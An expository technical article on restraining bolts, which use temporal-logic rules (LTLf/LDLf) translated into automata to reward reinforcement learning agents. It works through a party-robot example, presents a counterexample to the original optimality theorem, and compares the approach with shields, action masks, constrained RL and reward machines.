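# Restraining bolts: constraining reinforcement learning agents with temporal-logic specifications

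## Rewards that depend on history, and the logic that describes them

A restraining bolt is a module that a designer attaches to a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, to change what it learns to do. The bolt holds rules about whole sequences of events, each written in a temporal logic, and gives the agent extra reward when events satisfy them. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019), from Sapienza University of Rome, introduced the idea and took the name from Star Wars. The official databank entry *Restraining Bolt* describes the film version as a small cylindrical device that restricts a droid's actions once connected to its systems. The research version influences the agent only through reward and a signal of how far each rule has progressed, and does not block any actions.

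The standard example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot earns a reward for every completed delivery, so on its own it learns the shortest way to bring anything to anyone. It cannot tell guests apart, and it keeps no record of who has received what. The host wants every person to get exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. One part of that request, "exactly one drink" for a single guest, is enough to illustrate most of the theory.

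### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually takes the world to be a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function Tr that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that attaches a number to each move from state s to state s′ by action a. The learner knows S and A but neither Tr nor R, so it has to try actions and see what follows. The result of learning is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

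r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A small γ favours immediate rewards and a large one gives more weight to later rewards, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, explains. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps further off counts for about 35% of its face value; at γ = 0.5 it counts for a tenth of one per cent.

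The word "Markov" stands for an assumption: the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, whatever came before. Under that assumption, and with discounting, some optimal policy needs to look only at the current state. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, rely on this. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects it after each step:

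Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next.

### Why the current state is not enough

Consider a party with one guest and three time steps, where the robot should serve exactly one drink. The robot stands beside the guest with a full tray, and at each step it either delivers a drink or waits. Its state records neither the time nor past deliveries, so the state is the same at every step. A deterministic policy must therefore always deliver, which serves three drinks, or always wait, which serves none. If the robot instead delivers with probability p at each step, it serves exactly one drink with probability 3p(1 − p)², which is at most 4/9, at p = 1/3. No policy over this state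 does better, but a robot that remembered whether the guest already had a drink could succeed every time.

A first delivery should earn a reward and a second should not, but both are the same action in the same state, so the reward function R can assign them only one value. Q-learning also has only one table entry for "deliver" in that state, which ends up blending the two cases.

A reward that depends on the history of the run in this way is non-Markovian. In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) give the examples of a robot that should bring coffee whenever someone has asked for it and a robot that may enter a restricted area only after obtaining permission. Formally, the reward becomes a function of the whole sequence of states and actions so far. A designer can't write this function out as a table, because there are infinitely many possible histories.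 For the coffee robot, a designer could add one bit to the state by hand to record whether someone has asked. Doing the same for an arbitrary rule requires a language for stating the rule and a mechanical way to work out which bits to add.

### Temporal logic on finite traces

The language is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. Linear temporal logic itself began in computer science as a way of specifying concurrent programs, and its formulas describe runs that never end. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), examined what happens to the same formulas when the run stops. A trace is then a finite sequence of situations, and each situation settles which basic propositions are true. The basic propositions used here are called fluents. LTLf combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators:

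- Next: ○φ holds at a step if there is a following step and φ holds there.
- Until: φ U ψ holds at a step if ψ holds then or at some later step of the trace, and φ holds at every step before that.

Two abbreviations are used most often in practice. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is short for true U φ and means that φ holds now or at some later step in the trace. "Always φ", written □φ, is short for ¬◇¬φ and means that φ holds at every step from now to the last. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step.

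Let d be the fluent "a drink is delivered now". The rule "exactly one drink" is then

◇d ∧ □(d → ¬○◇d)

or, in words: eventually d, and always, if d, then not next eventually d. The first half demands at least one delivery and the second half rules out another one after it.

On finite traces, the order of "not" and "next" matters. Suppose the robot waits and then delivers on the last step. No step follows, so ○◇d is false, ¬○◇d is true, and the trace satisfies the rule as it should. If the rule were ○¬◇d, "next, never again d", it would require a following step, and the robot would fail because it served its one drink at the end. On infinite traces the two versions mean the same. De Giacomo and Vardi also point out that "always eventually φ" and "eventually always φ", which are different properties on infinite traces, both mean "φ holds at the last step" on finite ones.

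LTLf also has gaps. It has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic over finite sequences, and this is too little to say that a trace has an even number of steps, or that two conditions which may hold together alternate strictly from start to finish. "The guest has received an even number of drinks" is out of reach for the same reason. Regular expressions, the patterns familiar from text search, handle all three easily, but they have no direct way of saying "not" or "and". De Giacomo and Vardi therefore proposed LDLf, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which puts regular expressions inside logical formulas. Its central construct ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace, beginning now, matches the pattern ρ and leads to a point where φ holds. The companion [ρ]φ means that every matching stretch leads to such a point. Patterns are built with a semicolon for "followed by", a plus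 sign for "or" and a star for "any number of times". In LDLf the one-drink rule reads

⟨(¬d)\*; d; (¬d)\*⟩end

that is, some steps without a delivery, one delivery, some more steps without one, and then the end of the trace. The extra power is free by the usual measure: deciding whether any trace at all satisfies a formula belongs to the same complexity class (PSPACE-complete) for both logics.

### The automaton for one drink

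Every LTLf or LDLf formula has a matching deterministic finite automaton. This machine has finitely many states, reads a trace one situation at a time, and ends in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. The automaton for "exactly one drink" has three states.

| Automaton state | If a drink is delivered | If not | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None served (start) | One served | None served | No |
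| One served | More than one served | One served | Yes |
| More than one served | More than one served | More than one served | No |

On the trace (wait, deliver, wait), the automaton stays in "none served" for one step, then moves to "one served" and remains there, so it accepts. On the trace (deliver, wait, deliver), it moves to "one served", stays there for one step, and ends in "more than one served", so it rejects.

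The states "none served" and "more than one served" are both non-accepting, but they call for different behaviour. The robot can still succeed from "none served", but nothing it does later can undo serving a second drink. The usual name for such a dead end is a sink state, which *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), a paper on robot planning, defines as a non-accepting state from which no accepting state is reachable. The automaton thus monitors the robot's progress as it acts, and its current state contains everything about the past that still matters to the rule. It omits who got the drink, when they got it, and how long the robot took beforehand.

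### The product construction

Brafman and colleagues use the automaton to turn the history-dependent problem back into an ordinary one. They start from an MDP whose reward is a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), meaning that the agent receives rᵢ at every step at which the trace so far satisfies φᵢ. They build an automaton for each formula, with state set Qᵢ, and form a larger MDP with the states

S′ = Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S.

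Each state of the new model combines a state of the old model with the current state of every automaton. The actions are unchanged. When the agent acts, the old part of the state changes with the same probabilities as before, and each automaton takes the one step its transition rule allows. The reward is the sum of the rᵢ whose automata are in an accepting state after the move. This sum depends only on the new model's current state and the latest move, so the reward is Markovian again.

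In the one-drink example the single state at the guest's side splits into three. Suppose the rule pays 1 at each step at which it holds, let γ be 0.9, leave aside the robot's own reward for deliveries, and let the party go on without end. The correct Q-values are then easy to work out:

| Automaton state | Value of delivering | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None served | 10 | 9 |
| One served | 0 | 10 |
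| More than one served | 0 | 0 |

The rows show that the best policy is to deliver at once and then wait forever. Delivering and waiting each have a separate entry for each stage of the rule, which avoids the blending that spoiled the original table.

The general theorem is that the extended MDP is equivalent to the original problem. Brafman and colleagues take their definition of equivalence from Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996). It requires every original state to have a counterpart in the new model, corresponding moves to have equal probabilities, and corresponding histories to receive equal rewards. The proof relies on the automata being deterministic. Each automaton can follow only one path for a given history of the original process, so the history has exactly one counterpart in the extended model. Each automaton accepts exactly when its formula holds, so the rewards agree at every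 step. An optimal policy for the extended MDP therefore yields an optimal one for the original. The agent runs the automata alongside the process and takes the action that the extended policy prescribes for their current states and the current state of the world.

An agent can learn without anyone writing down the extended model. Q-learning and Sarsa do not apply to rewards on whole traces, but De Giacomo and colleagues note that they work as usual once the agent behaves as though its world had the extended form. The agent only has to observe the automaton states along with its own. In Brafman and colleagues' version, the formulas concern properties already in the agent's state. The restraining bolt fills the gap for agents like the party robot, which has no access to the properties it would need.

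The timing of rewards matters because the theorem preserves whatever reward the designer chose, sensible or not. If a robot is rewarded at every step, and it keeps to one drink for eight steps before serving a second, it keeps the eight rewards it has already collected. A designer who cares only about the finished evening can reward complete traces instead. Brafman and colleagues do this by adding a "stop" action, which makes a new proposition "done" true and ends the run, and by tying every reward to "done". The robot that served two drinks then earns nothing from the rule. The best behaviour can therefore differ between the two schemes.

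### How large the automaton can get

The method requires extra states. Translating an LDLf formula into its automaton first produces a nondeterministic automaton, one that may have several possible next states, whose size can be exponential in the length of the formula. Making that automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially again, so the result is doubly exponential in the worst case. This growth is sometimes unavoidable. For temporal logic on infinite traces, *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) describes a family of properties whose formulas grow in proportion to n while their deterministic automata need at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is more than four billion at n = 5.

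Formulas that people write for a purpose tend to produce automata much smaller than the worst case. Brafman and colleagues call the size "actually manageable" in most cases, and Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis*, give some indirect support. Every formula has a unique smallest automaton, and they compared two ways of computing it on 1,000 randomly combined formulas and several families of games. One way first builds an automaton that reads traces backwards, whose size is at most a single exponential in the size of the formula. These backward automata were often as large as the forward ones, or larger, so the forward automata mostly did not show the second exponential growth that theory allows. Even so, building the automaton remained the slowest part of synthesis, the task of computing a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever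 the environment does.

More recent figures support this. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) reports on 1,145 competition benchmarks, each a conjunction of 2 to 50 formulas. With a limit of 300 seconds, the tool ran out of time building the individual automata on only 30 of them. The test is favourable because the tool translated each conjunct separately, but the product construction also translates a list of reward formulas one by one.

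Translating the formulas separately still leaves many states to handle, because the automata's sizes multiply when they run side by side. Ten guests with a three-state drink automaton each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations for every state of the robot, and a snack rule for each guest would square that number. Brafman and colleagues prove that if each automaton is as small as possible, the combination has no redundant states either, provided that the rewards for different formulas must be kept apart. They also show how to compute automaton states step by step during a run, which avoids building combinations that never arise. A learner that estimates the values of states by visiting them repeatedly must still do this for the combinations that do arise.

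## How the restraining bolt works, and when its theorem holds

The party robot observes neither ages nor identities, so De Giacomo and colleagues have the bolt read them for the automata. They released the work as a preprint, *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals*, in July 2018 and published it under its present title at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning, in July 2019. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) condensed it to four pages for the AAAI conference in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*.

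### Two descriptions of one world

A feature is a function that assigns a value, such as a number, a colour, or true or false, to every state of the world. The agent observes some features and the bolt observes others. For simplicity, De Giacomo and colleagues assume the two sets do not overlap.

The agent is an MDP whose states S are the possible combinations of values of the agent features. The restraining bolt is a pair

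RB = ⟨L, {(φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ)}⟩

where L is the set of all combinations of truth values that the bolt's fluents can take (2ᵏ combinations for k fluents). Each φᵢ is an LTLf or LDLf formula over these fluents, and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it.

At the party, the agent features are the robot's own position and the locations of the drinks, the snacks and the people. The bolt observes who each person is, how old they are and what they have received. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a commercial face-recognition service could provide some of this information.

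Knowledge representation, the branch of AI that describes the world in logic, would normally require axioms to connect the two descriptions, which the 2020 summary calls "glue". Reinforcement learning doesn't need these axioms because the world, or a simulator of it, produces both descriptions at every step, and the agent learns by trial which of its actions lead to the bolt's rewards. A designer can therefore attach the same bolt to different agents, or different bolts to the same agent, but must know roughly how large the agent's own rewards are to scale the bolt's rewards to match. Favorito (2022), in *Automata-Theoretic Techniques for Reasoning and Learning in Linear-Time Temporal Logics*, a doctoral thesis by one of the bolt's inventors, mentions this requirement but does not discuss how to choose the scale.

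### One step of the loop

Suppose the agent is in state s and the automata are in states q = (q₁, …, qₘ). One step then runs as follows.

1. The agent chooses an action a on the basis of q and s.
2. The world changes.
3. The agent reads its new features s′ and receives its own reward R(s, a, s′).
4. The bolt reads the new fluents ℓ′ and advances every automaton, so that qᵢ′ = δᵢ(qᵢ, ℓ′), where δᵢ is the transition rule of automaton i.
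5. The bolt sends the agent the new automaton states q′, together with the sum of the rewards rᵢ whose automata are now in an accepting state.

For instance, when the robot brings a guest a first drink, the one-drink automaton moves from "none served" to "one served". The agent receives the reward and a code for the new automaton state, but never the fluents. Without the code, the agent could not tell a first delivery from a second. Favorito notes that any code that distinguishes the automaton states will work, so the agent may receive the number 1 without being told what it means. According to the 2020 summary, an agent needs only one extra variable to hold the code, and the same variable works for any bolt.

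The loop also assumes that the agent and the bolt take their readings at the same moments. Favorito counts this among the method's strongest assumptions. If a camera supplied the bolt with thirty readings for every action of the robot, "next" in a formula would mean the next camera frame, not the next action. To fix this, Favorito proposes a "clock", a function that selects which readings reach the bolt.

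### Paying at the end of an episode

The bolt evaluates its formulas after every step, so it too can reward the agent for following a rule that the agent later breaks. For tasks that end, De Giacomo and colleagues include a fluent called Done. It becomes true when the world reaches a final configuration, such as the end of a game, in which no action changes anything or earns further reward.

A designer can then replace a formula φ with φ ∧ ◇Done. The new formula is false until the episode ends, so the bolt gives its reward at most once, and only if φ holds for the complete trace. Done is a fact about the world that the bolt observes, whereas in Brafman and colleagues' version the agent ended the run itself with a "stop" action. The next episode starts a new trace, with all automata back in their initial states.

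### The theorem and its proof

The agent has to maximise the expected discounted sum of its own rewards and the bolt's. De Giacomo and colleagues allow any policy that bases its choice on the history of automaton states and agent states, but not on the fluents. Their main result, Theorem 6, is that some optimal policy depends only on the current automaton states q and agent state s, so the agent can ignore the history. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the states Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S will find such a policy.

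The proof starts with a large model and then reduces it. De Giacomo and colleagues first assume that the current agent state s, the current fluents ℓ and the action a together determine the probabilities of the next agent state and fluents. They call this assumption loose because the fluents can include anything that affects the future, even if no formula mentions it. The result is a decision process with states (s, ℓ) and history-dependent rewards. The agent's own rewards are also expressed as formulas, one for each possible transition from s to s′ under action a.

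They then apply the product construction, which yields an MDP with states (q, s, ℓ). What remains is to remove ℓ, because the agent cannot see it. The rewards pose no difficulty: they depend on q′ and on the agent's own move, and ℓ does not enter. For the values of states, the proof uses Bellman's equation, according to which the value of a state is the average, over all possible next states, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

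v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) [reward + γ v(q′, s′, ℓ′)]

Here a is the action that the policy selects, and the sum runs over all q′, s′ and ℓ′. On the right-hand side, ℓ now appears only in the probability. De Giacomo and colleagues observe that one can compute q′ from q and ℓ′ without knowing ℓ, and they conclude that ℓ can be struck from the condition, which leaves only

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a).

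If this is right, nothing on the right-hand side depends on ℓ, so the value is really a function v(q, s). Summing over ℓ′ then gives

v(q, s) = Σ P(q′, s′ | q, s, a) [reward + γ v(q′, s′)],

which is Bellman's equation for the small MDP that the agent learns on.

### The step that fails

The observation about q′ is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The probability is a product of two factors:

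P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a) × [q′ = δ(q, ℓ′)]

The bracket equals 1 if the automata move as their rules require and 0 otherwise. The observation shows that ℓ does not appear in the bracket, but ℓ still appears in the other factor because what is true now can affect what is true next.

The theorem fails in a simple example with a locked door. The agent has a single state and two actions, left and right. Going left permanently sets a hidden fluent u ("unlocked") to true. Going right makes the fluent g ("open") true if u already holds, and otherwise does nothing. Both fluents start false. The bolt has one formula, ◇g ("eventually open"), and gives a reward of 1 at every step at which it holds. The agent has no rewards of its own. The example meets the proof's assumption because u, g and the action determine what happens next.

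The automaton for ◇g has two states, "not yet open" and "opened". The agent receives the same input at every step until the door opens. With γ = 0.9 and a run that never ends, the possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy until the door opens | Result | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | Unlocked, never opened | 0 |
| Always right | Never unlocked | 0 |
| Left or right by the toss of a coin | Opens after four steps on average | About 7.4 |
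| Left, then right | Opens at step two | 9 |

"Left, then right" is an admissible policy because the history of automaton and agent states has one entry at the first step and two at the second. A policy that always takes the same action for a given q and s earns nothing, so Theorem 6 is false as stated. Allowing random choice doesn't make it true, since the best policy without memory is to flip a fair coin, which still earns less than 9.

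The first problem in the proof comes before its last step. In the product construction, some optimal policy needs only the current (q, s, ℓ). From this, De Giacomo and colleagues infer that an agent restricted to q and s needs only their current values, "without loss of generality". But an agent that cannot see ℓ may be able to work out something about it from the past, as the agent at the door can by remembering that it went left.

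The small MDP also lacks definite transition probabilities in this example. From "not yet open", the chance that going right opens the door is 1 if the agent has gone left before and 0 otherwise. The theorem's construction averages over the hidden fluents, which gives a number that depends on the agent's earlier behaviour.

This could mislead a designer who looks only at training rewards. Suppose the agent has settled on going right but takes one action in five at random, the exploration rate in De Giacomo and colleagues' experiments. It then goes left about once in ten steps. The door opens after eleven steps on average, but the agent never opens it when exploration is switched off.

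### Discussions by the bolt's own group

*Symbol Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning agents for non-Markovian rewards*, a master's thesis by Cipollone (2020) that De Giacomo supervised, comes close to identifying the problem. Cipollone derives the theorem from the fact that the rewards do not depend on the fluents once q and s are given, and remarks that a formal proof would have to show the same for the values of states. In the locked-door example, this holds for the rewards but not for the values. The reward depends only on whether the door has been opened, but while the door is shut, the best achievable value is 10 if it is unlocked and 9 if it is locked.

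Favorito's thesis repeats the 2019 proof, including the faulty step, and leaves the question of when separate features are effective to future work. It also distinguishes the bolt from a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that sees only part of what matters. Favorito argues that in a POMDP one can only estimate the missing features, whereas with a bolt they "remain visible but are simply not used by the RL agent". This difference matters to the designer, who can build the bolt around accurate sensors, but it matters little to the agent, because a fluent it never receives is hidden from it. Remembering the past can therefore help the agent for the same reason as in any POMDP.

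### Two ways to repair the theorem

The proof holds if the current fluents add no information about the next q and s beyond what the current q, s and action provide. The fluents may still change at random, as long as the probabilities depend only on what the agent receives and does.

One way to guarantee this is a labelling function, a rule that says which fluents are true in each state of the agent. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, define the bolt this way in their work at TU Wien. Let Lab(s) be the set of fluents true in state s. Their automata read Lab(s) together with the action a, so the extended model has the transition probabilities

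P(q′, s′ | q, s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if qᵢ′ = δᵢ(qᵢ, Lab(s) ∪ {a}) for every i, and 0 otherwise.

There are no hidden fluents left to drop, so Brafman and colleagues' equivalence result still applies. Neufeld and colleagues say they depart from the 2019 construction by including actions, because norms often forbid an act regardless of the state it leads to. But the labelling function is the more important change for the theorem's soundness.

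This requires the agent's state to determine the value of every fluent, although the agent does not have to know the labelling function. The locked-door example has no such function, because the agent has only one state and u would have to be always true or always false. The party example has one for ages if every guest keeps the same seat, because the seat then determines who the guest is and therefore the guest's age. If the guests move around, the robot can be in the same state in front of an adult and in front of a child, and it learns which one it was from the bolt's reward only after handing over the beer.

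The other repair keeps the feature sets separate and uses the automaton states to supply the missing information. In the locked-door example, the designer can add the formula □◇u with a reward of zero, which leaves the objective unchanged. On finite traces, "always eventually u" means that u holds at the last step, so its automaton has two states that track the current value of u. The agent can now tell "locked" from "unlocked" and can succeed with a fixed rule of going left if the door is locked and right if it is unlocked.

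Adding such a formula for every fluent would make the theorem true for any bolt. It would also reveal to the agent everything the bolt observes, and each fluent could double the number of automaton-state combinations the agent has to learn about. A designer would want to pass on only the fluents that matter, but choosing them requires some of the knowledge about the world that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

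Cipollone describes a class of problems in which finite memory is always enough. If a finite automaton could determine every hidden proposition from past and current observations, the partially observed problem has an equivalent ordinary MDP. The locked door belongs to this class if the agent's own actions count as observations, since the door is unlocked exactly when the agent has gone left before. The result does not provide a way to build that MDP when the dynamics are unknown. Cipollone suggests that bolt formulas chosen to reproduce the environment's rewards might supply the memory, but concedes that they would make the rewards Markovian without reproducing the full dynamics. The door example shows that Markovian rewards alone are not sufficient.

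### Whether the original experiments meet the condition

Some of the 2019 test problems satisfy the condition. Sapientino is a children's game in which a small robot moves over a grid and beeps on coloured cells. Its bolt reads the colour of the current cell and whether the robot has just beeped, and the robot's position and last action determine both. In the party experiment, the guests sat at fixed, known places. What each guest has already received depends on the past, but the automata record the part of that history relevant to the rule.

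Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, does not satisfy the theorem's condition. The agent observes the paddle's horizontal position and the ball's position and direction. Only the bolt observes the bricks, and its formula requires the agent to clear the columns from left to right. Whether the ball rebounds depends on whether a brick is still in its path, so the same agent state and action can lead to different next states. The automaton state helps a little because it reflects which columns are complete, but it does not show which bricks remain in an unfinished column.

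The agents still learned to clear the columns in order. This does not contradict the counterexample, because the theorem guarantees an optimal policy, while De Giacomo and colleagues ran each experiment only long enough to find a policy that met the specification, which was "in general not optimal". Missing information also matters less in Breakout than in the locked-door problem. The agent sees which way the ball is travelling after each rebound, usually with time to move the paddle, so it can often recover from not having known that a brick was there.

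## What the agents learned, and what the method does not guarantee

### The 2019 experiments

De Giacomo and colleagues trained all their agents in simulation, on Breakout, Sapientino and the party problem, using n-step Sarsa. This method adds up the next n rewards before correcting its estimates, whereas plain Sarsa corrects them after each reward. They set n to 100, γ to 0.999 and the exploration rate to 0.2. They reported that the general course of learning did not depend on these values.

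| Task | What the agent can do | What the bolt rewards | Time limit | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks | Move the paddle and fire upwards | Clearing columns from left to right | 5 minutes | All columns |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks | Move the paddle only | The same | 1 hour | All columns |
| Sapientino | Step in four directions | Visiting two cells of each of seven colours, with the colours in order | 3 minutes | 14 |
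| Sapientino | Drive forwards or backwards, and turn | Visiting all three cells of each colour, in order | 1 hour | 21 |
| Party | Move, pick up and deliver | One drink and one snack for each of two guests, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes | 4 |

The agents solved every task, and the party robot needed only about one of its three allotted minutes. The two Breakout agents learned different policies with the same bolt, which supports the claim that a designer can reuse a bolt unchanged on another agent.

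The experiments' design makes it hard to judge how reliable the method is. Each time limit was long enough to guarantee a compliant policy. The scores are for the best policy found so far, tested without random actions, so they would not show whether a later policy had become worse. Nobody counted how often the agents broke the rules while learning. The software also used reward shaping, which gave the agent part of the bolt's reward early, as the automaton advanced. De Giacomo and colleagues do not describe this scheme, for lack of space, so a reader cannot tell how much of the learning speed came from it.

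The rule for ending episodes also limited what the agents learned. Each episode stopped when the automaton accepted, when success had become impossible, or when the agent had used up its allowance of actions. At the party, this meant the run ended as soon as both guests had a drink and a snack. The robot could learn not to bring a second drink while other deliveries were outstanding, but it got no practice in stopping once everyone had been served. If its owner left it running after the fourth delivery, its own reward for deliveries would still apply.

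### Learning the rule from examples

A designer may recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. For such cases, *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) describes how to build the bolt from examples. An expert agent performs the task, the bolt's sensors turn each run into a trace of fluents, and the expert labels each trace good or bad. An algorithm then looks for an automaton that accepts all the good traces and none of the bad ones, for use in a new agent's bolt.

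They use L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* normally relies on an oracle that knows the target automaton and answers two kinds of query: whether a given trace is good, and whether a candidate automaton is the right one. Here no such oracle exists, because the expert can do the task but doesn't know the automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore simulate one from the labelled traces:

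- For a single trace, the answer is "no" if the collection contains that trace with the label "bad", and "yes" in all other cases.
- For a candidate automaton, the answer is "yes" if it sorts every trace in the collection correctly. Otherwise L\* receives a trace that the candidate gets wrong and tries again.

Any trace not marked as bad thus counts as acceptable while L\* builds its candidates. If the expert never makes a mistake, the collection contains no bad traces, every answer is "yes", and L\* stops at a single-state automaton that accepts everything. The new agent would then earn the bolt's reward whatever it did. De Giacomo and colleagues do say that the method needs enough bad traces as well as good ones.

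WhiteMech's project page, *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, describes tests of the method on three games. In Breakout, the expert fired at the bricks and had no ball, while the learner had a ball and could not fire. The only good trace cleared three columns in order, and the bad ones included clearing just the first column or starting with the second. In a Minecraft-like game, the expert could jump straight to iron, wood or a factory, while the learner had to drive there. The rule carried over from expert to learner because the automaton reads only fluents, not actions.

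De Giacomo and colleagues report that the learner succeeded in all three games, but they give no scores. The labels came from formulas the researchers had written beforehand, so the experiments show that the method can recover a known rule from error-free labels, which is easier than learning from a person who sometimes mislabels a run.

### When the task pays more than the rule

De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee compliance during or after training, although the word "restraining" suggests it. "You can't teach pigs to fly", they write, since a designer may choose any fluents and any formula, including one that no behaviour of the agent could satisfy.

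An agent can also ignore a rule that it is perfectly able to follow. Let T be the discounted task reward that a policy expects to earn and B the discounted reward from the bolt. An agent that maximises the total will break the rule if

T(break) + B(break) > T(comply) + B(comply), or equivalently

T(break) − T(comply) > B(comply) − B(break).

Suppose a party with one guest lasts twenty steps. The robot can deliver a drink at every step for a reward of 1, and the bolt gives a reward of r at the end if the robot has delivered exactly one drink. Without discounting, twenty drinks earn 20 and one drink earns 1 + r, so the robot complies only if r is more than 19. At γ = 0.9, the twenty drinks are worth about 8.8, but the bolt's reward comes at the end and shrinks to 0.135r, so r has to exceed about 58. A designer who knows only the rough size of the agent's rewards could easily set r too low,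 since the required value also depends on the discount factor and the length of the party. Part of the later work at TU Wien was on choosing such values by algorithm.

A larger r doesn't prevent violations during training. The robot discovers that a second drink costs it the bolt's reward by serving one.

### Methods that block or limit

A shield prevents the violation itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the designer supplies a temporal-logic rule and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm treats the two as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves, and finds the actions that keep the agent in situations from which it can always stay safe. The shield then either removes all other actions from the agent's options or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. If the model is right, the agent obeys the rule from the first training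 step onwards. The paper describes the need for such a model as the method's main downside.

De Giacomo later worked on a lighter alternative to shields, which can take doubly exponential time to build. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) attaches a formula about the past to each action, and the agent may choose the action only while its formula holds. At the party, the robot may serve food to a guest only if it is holding food and has not served that guest food before. Checking a formula requires only the current fluents and the truth values of the formula's parts one step earlier, so the memory needed grows in proportion to the formula's length.

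Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn the best policy that respects the mask, as long as at least one action is always allowed. The agent also receives the current value of every fluent in the formulas, so the hidden-fluent problem behind Theorem 6 remains only for facts that no formula mentions. In *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, an earlier version of the work, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues found that a masked party robot can learn faster than one with the 2019 bolt. This fits a hypothesis they cite, that masking keeps an agent from exploring useless actions.

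A mask needs no model of the world, but its designer may need one to write it. In one example, the level of a hot-water tank must stay between 0 and 100 litres, and its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A shield's algorithm uses a model of the flows to work out when it is safe to open the valve. Varricchione and colleagues instead write the rule into the mask by hand, allowing the valve to open only when the level is 93 litres or less. Water enters at up to two litres a second, so three seconds of inflow can raise the level from 93 to 99.

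Masks and shields of this kind enforce only prohibitions. They can stop the robot from serving a second drink, but the robot still needs the reward to learn to serve the first. A bolt rewards the robot for serving exactly one drink, which covers both the requirement and the prohibition, but it doesn't enforce either.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps a separate account of costs and looks for the policy π that solves

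maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) < L,

where J_r is the expected discounted reward, J_c the expected discounted cost and L a limit. No amount of task reward can buy a policy that exceeds the limit, which removes the problem in the inequality above. But the limit applies to an average. If each spoiled evening costs 1 and L is 0.1, a policy that spoils one evening in twenty is acceptable.

Researchers disagree on whether constrained policy optimisation (2017), the best-known algorithm of this kind, guarantees that the agent satisfies its constraints during training. De Giacomo and colleagues cite it as a method that does, but Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, class it with methods that reach a safe policy only by the end of training.

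Reward machines are the method most similar to restraining bolts. The designer of a reward machine builds the automaton directly and assigns rewards to its transitions. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, point out that the automaton of an LTLf formula is itself a simple reward machine. A restraining bolt adds the translation from logic to an automaton and a separate set of sensors. Neither method provides guarantees.

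| Method | What the designer supplies | When it acts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt | Fluent sensors, formulas and rewards of the right size | After each action, through reward | No compliance, during or after training |
| Reward machine | An automaton with rewards, and a labelling function | After each action, through reward | No compliance, during or after training |
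| Constrained optimisation | A cost signal and a limit | When the algorithm updates the policy | Average cost below the limit, if learning reaches its goal |
| Shield | A safety rule and a model of the environment | Before an action takes effect | No violations at any time, if the model is right |
| Pure-past mask | Fluent sensors and a condition for each action | Before the agent chooses | No action whose condition fails |

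### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments confirm that penalties alone are a weak restraint. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) trained three simulated robots on five temporal-logic tasks, with 5 million steps of experience and five repetitions each. One rival method penalized the robot 1,000 points for every step in a forbidden region. It succeeded in 76% to 100% of test runs, depending on the robot, when the task was to reach two places in any order with no forbidden region, but in only 0% to 15% when the task was to reach one place and stay out of a forbidden region.

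Manganaris and colleagues' own method learns a separate estimate of whether an action will ever lead to a violation, and lets the robot choose only among actions that pass this check. The method succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs on the same task. When they replaced this worst-case estimate with the usual discounted sum of costs, average success on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75% to 5%.

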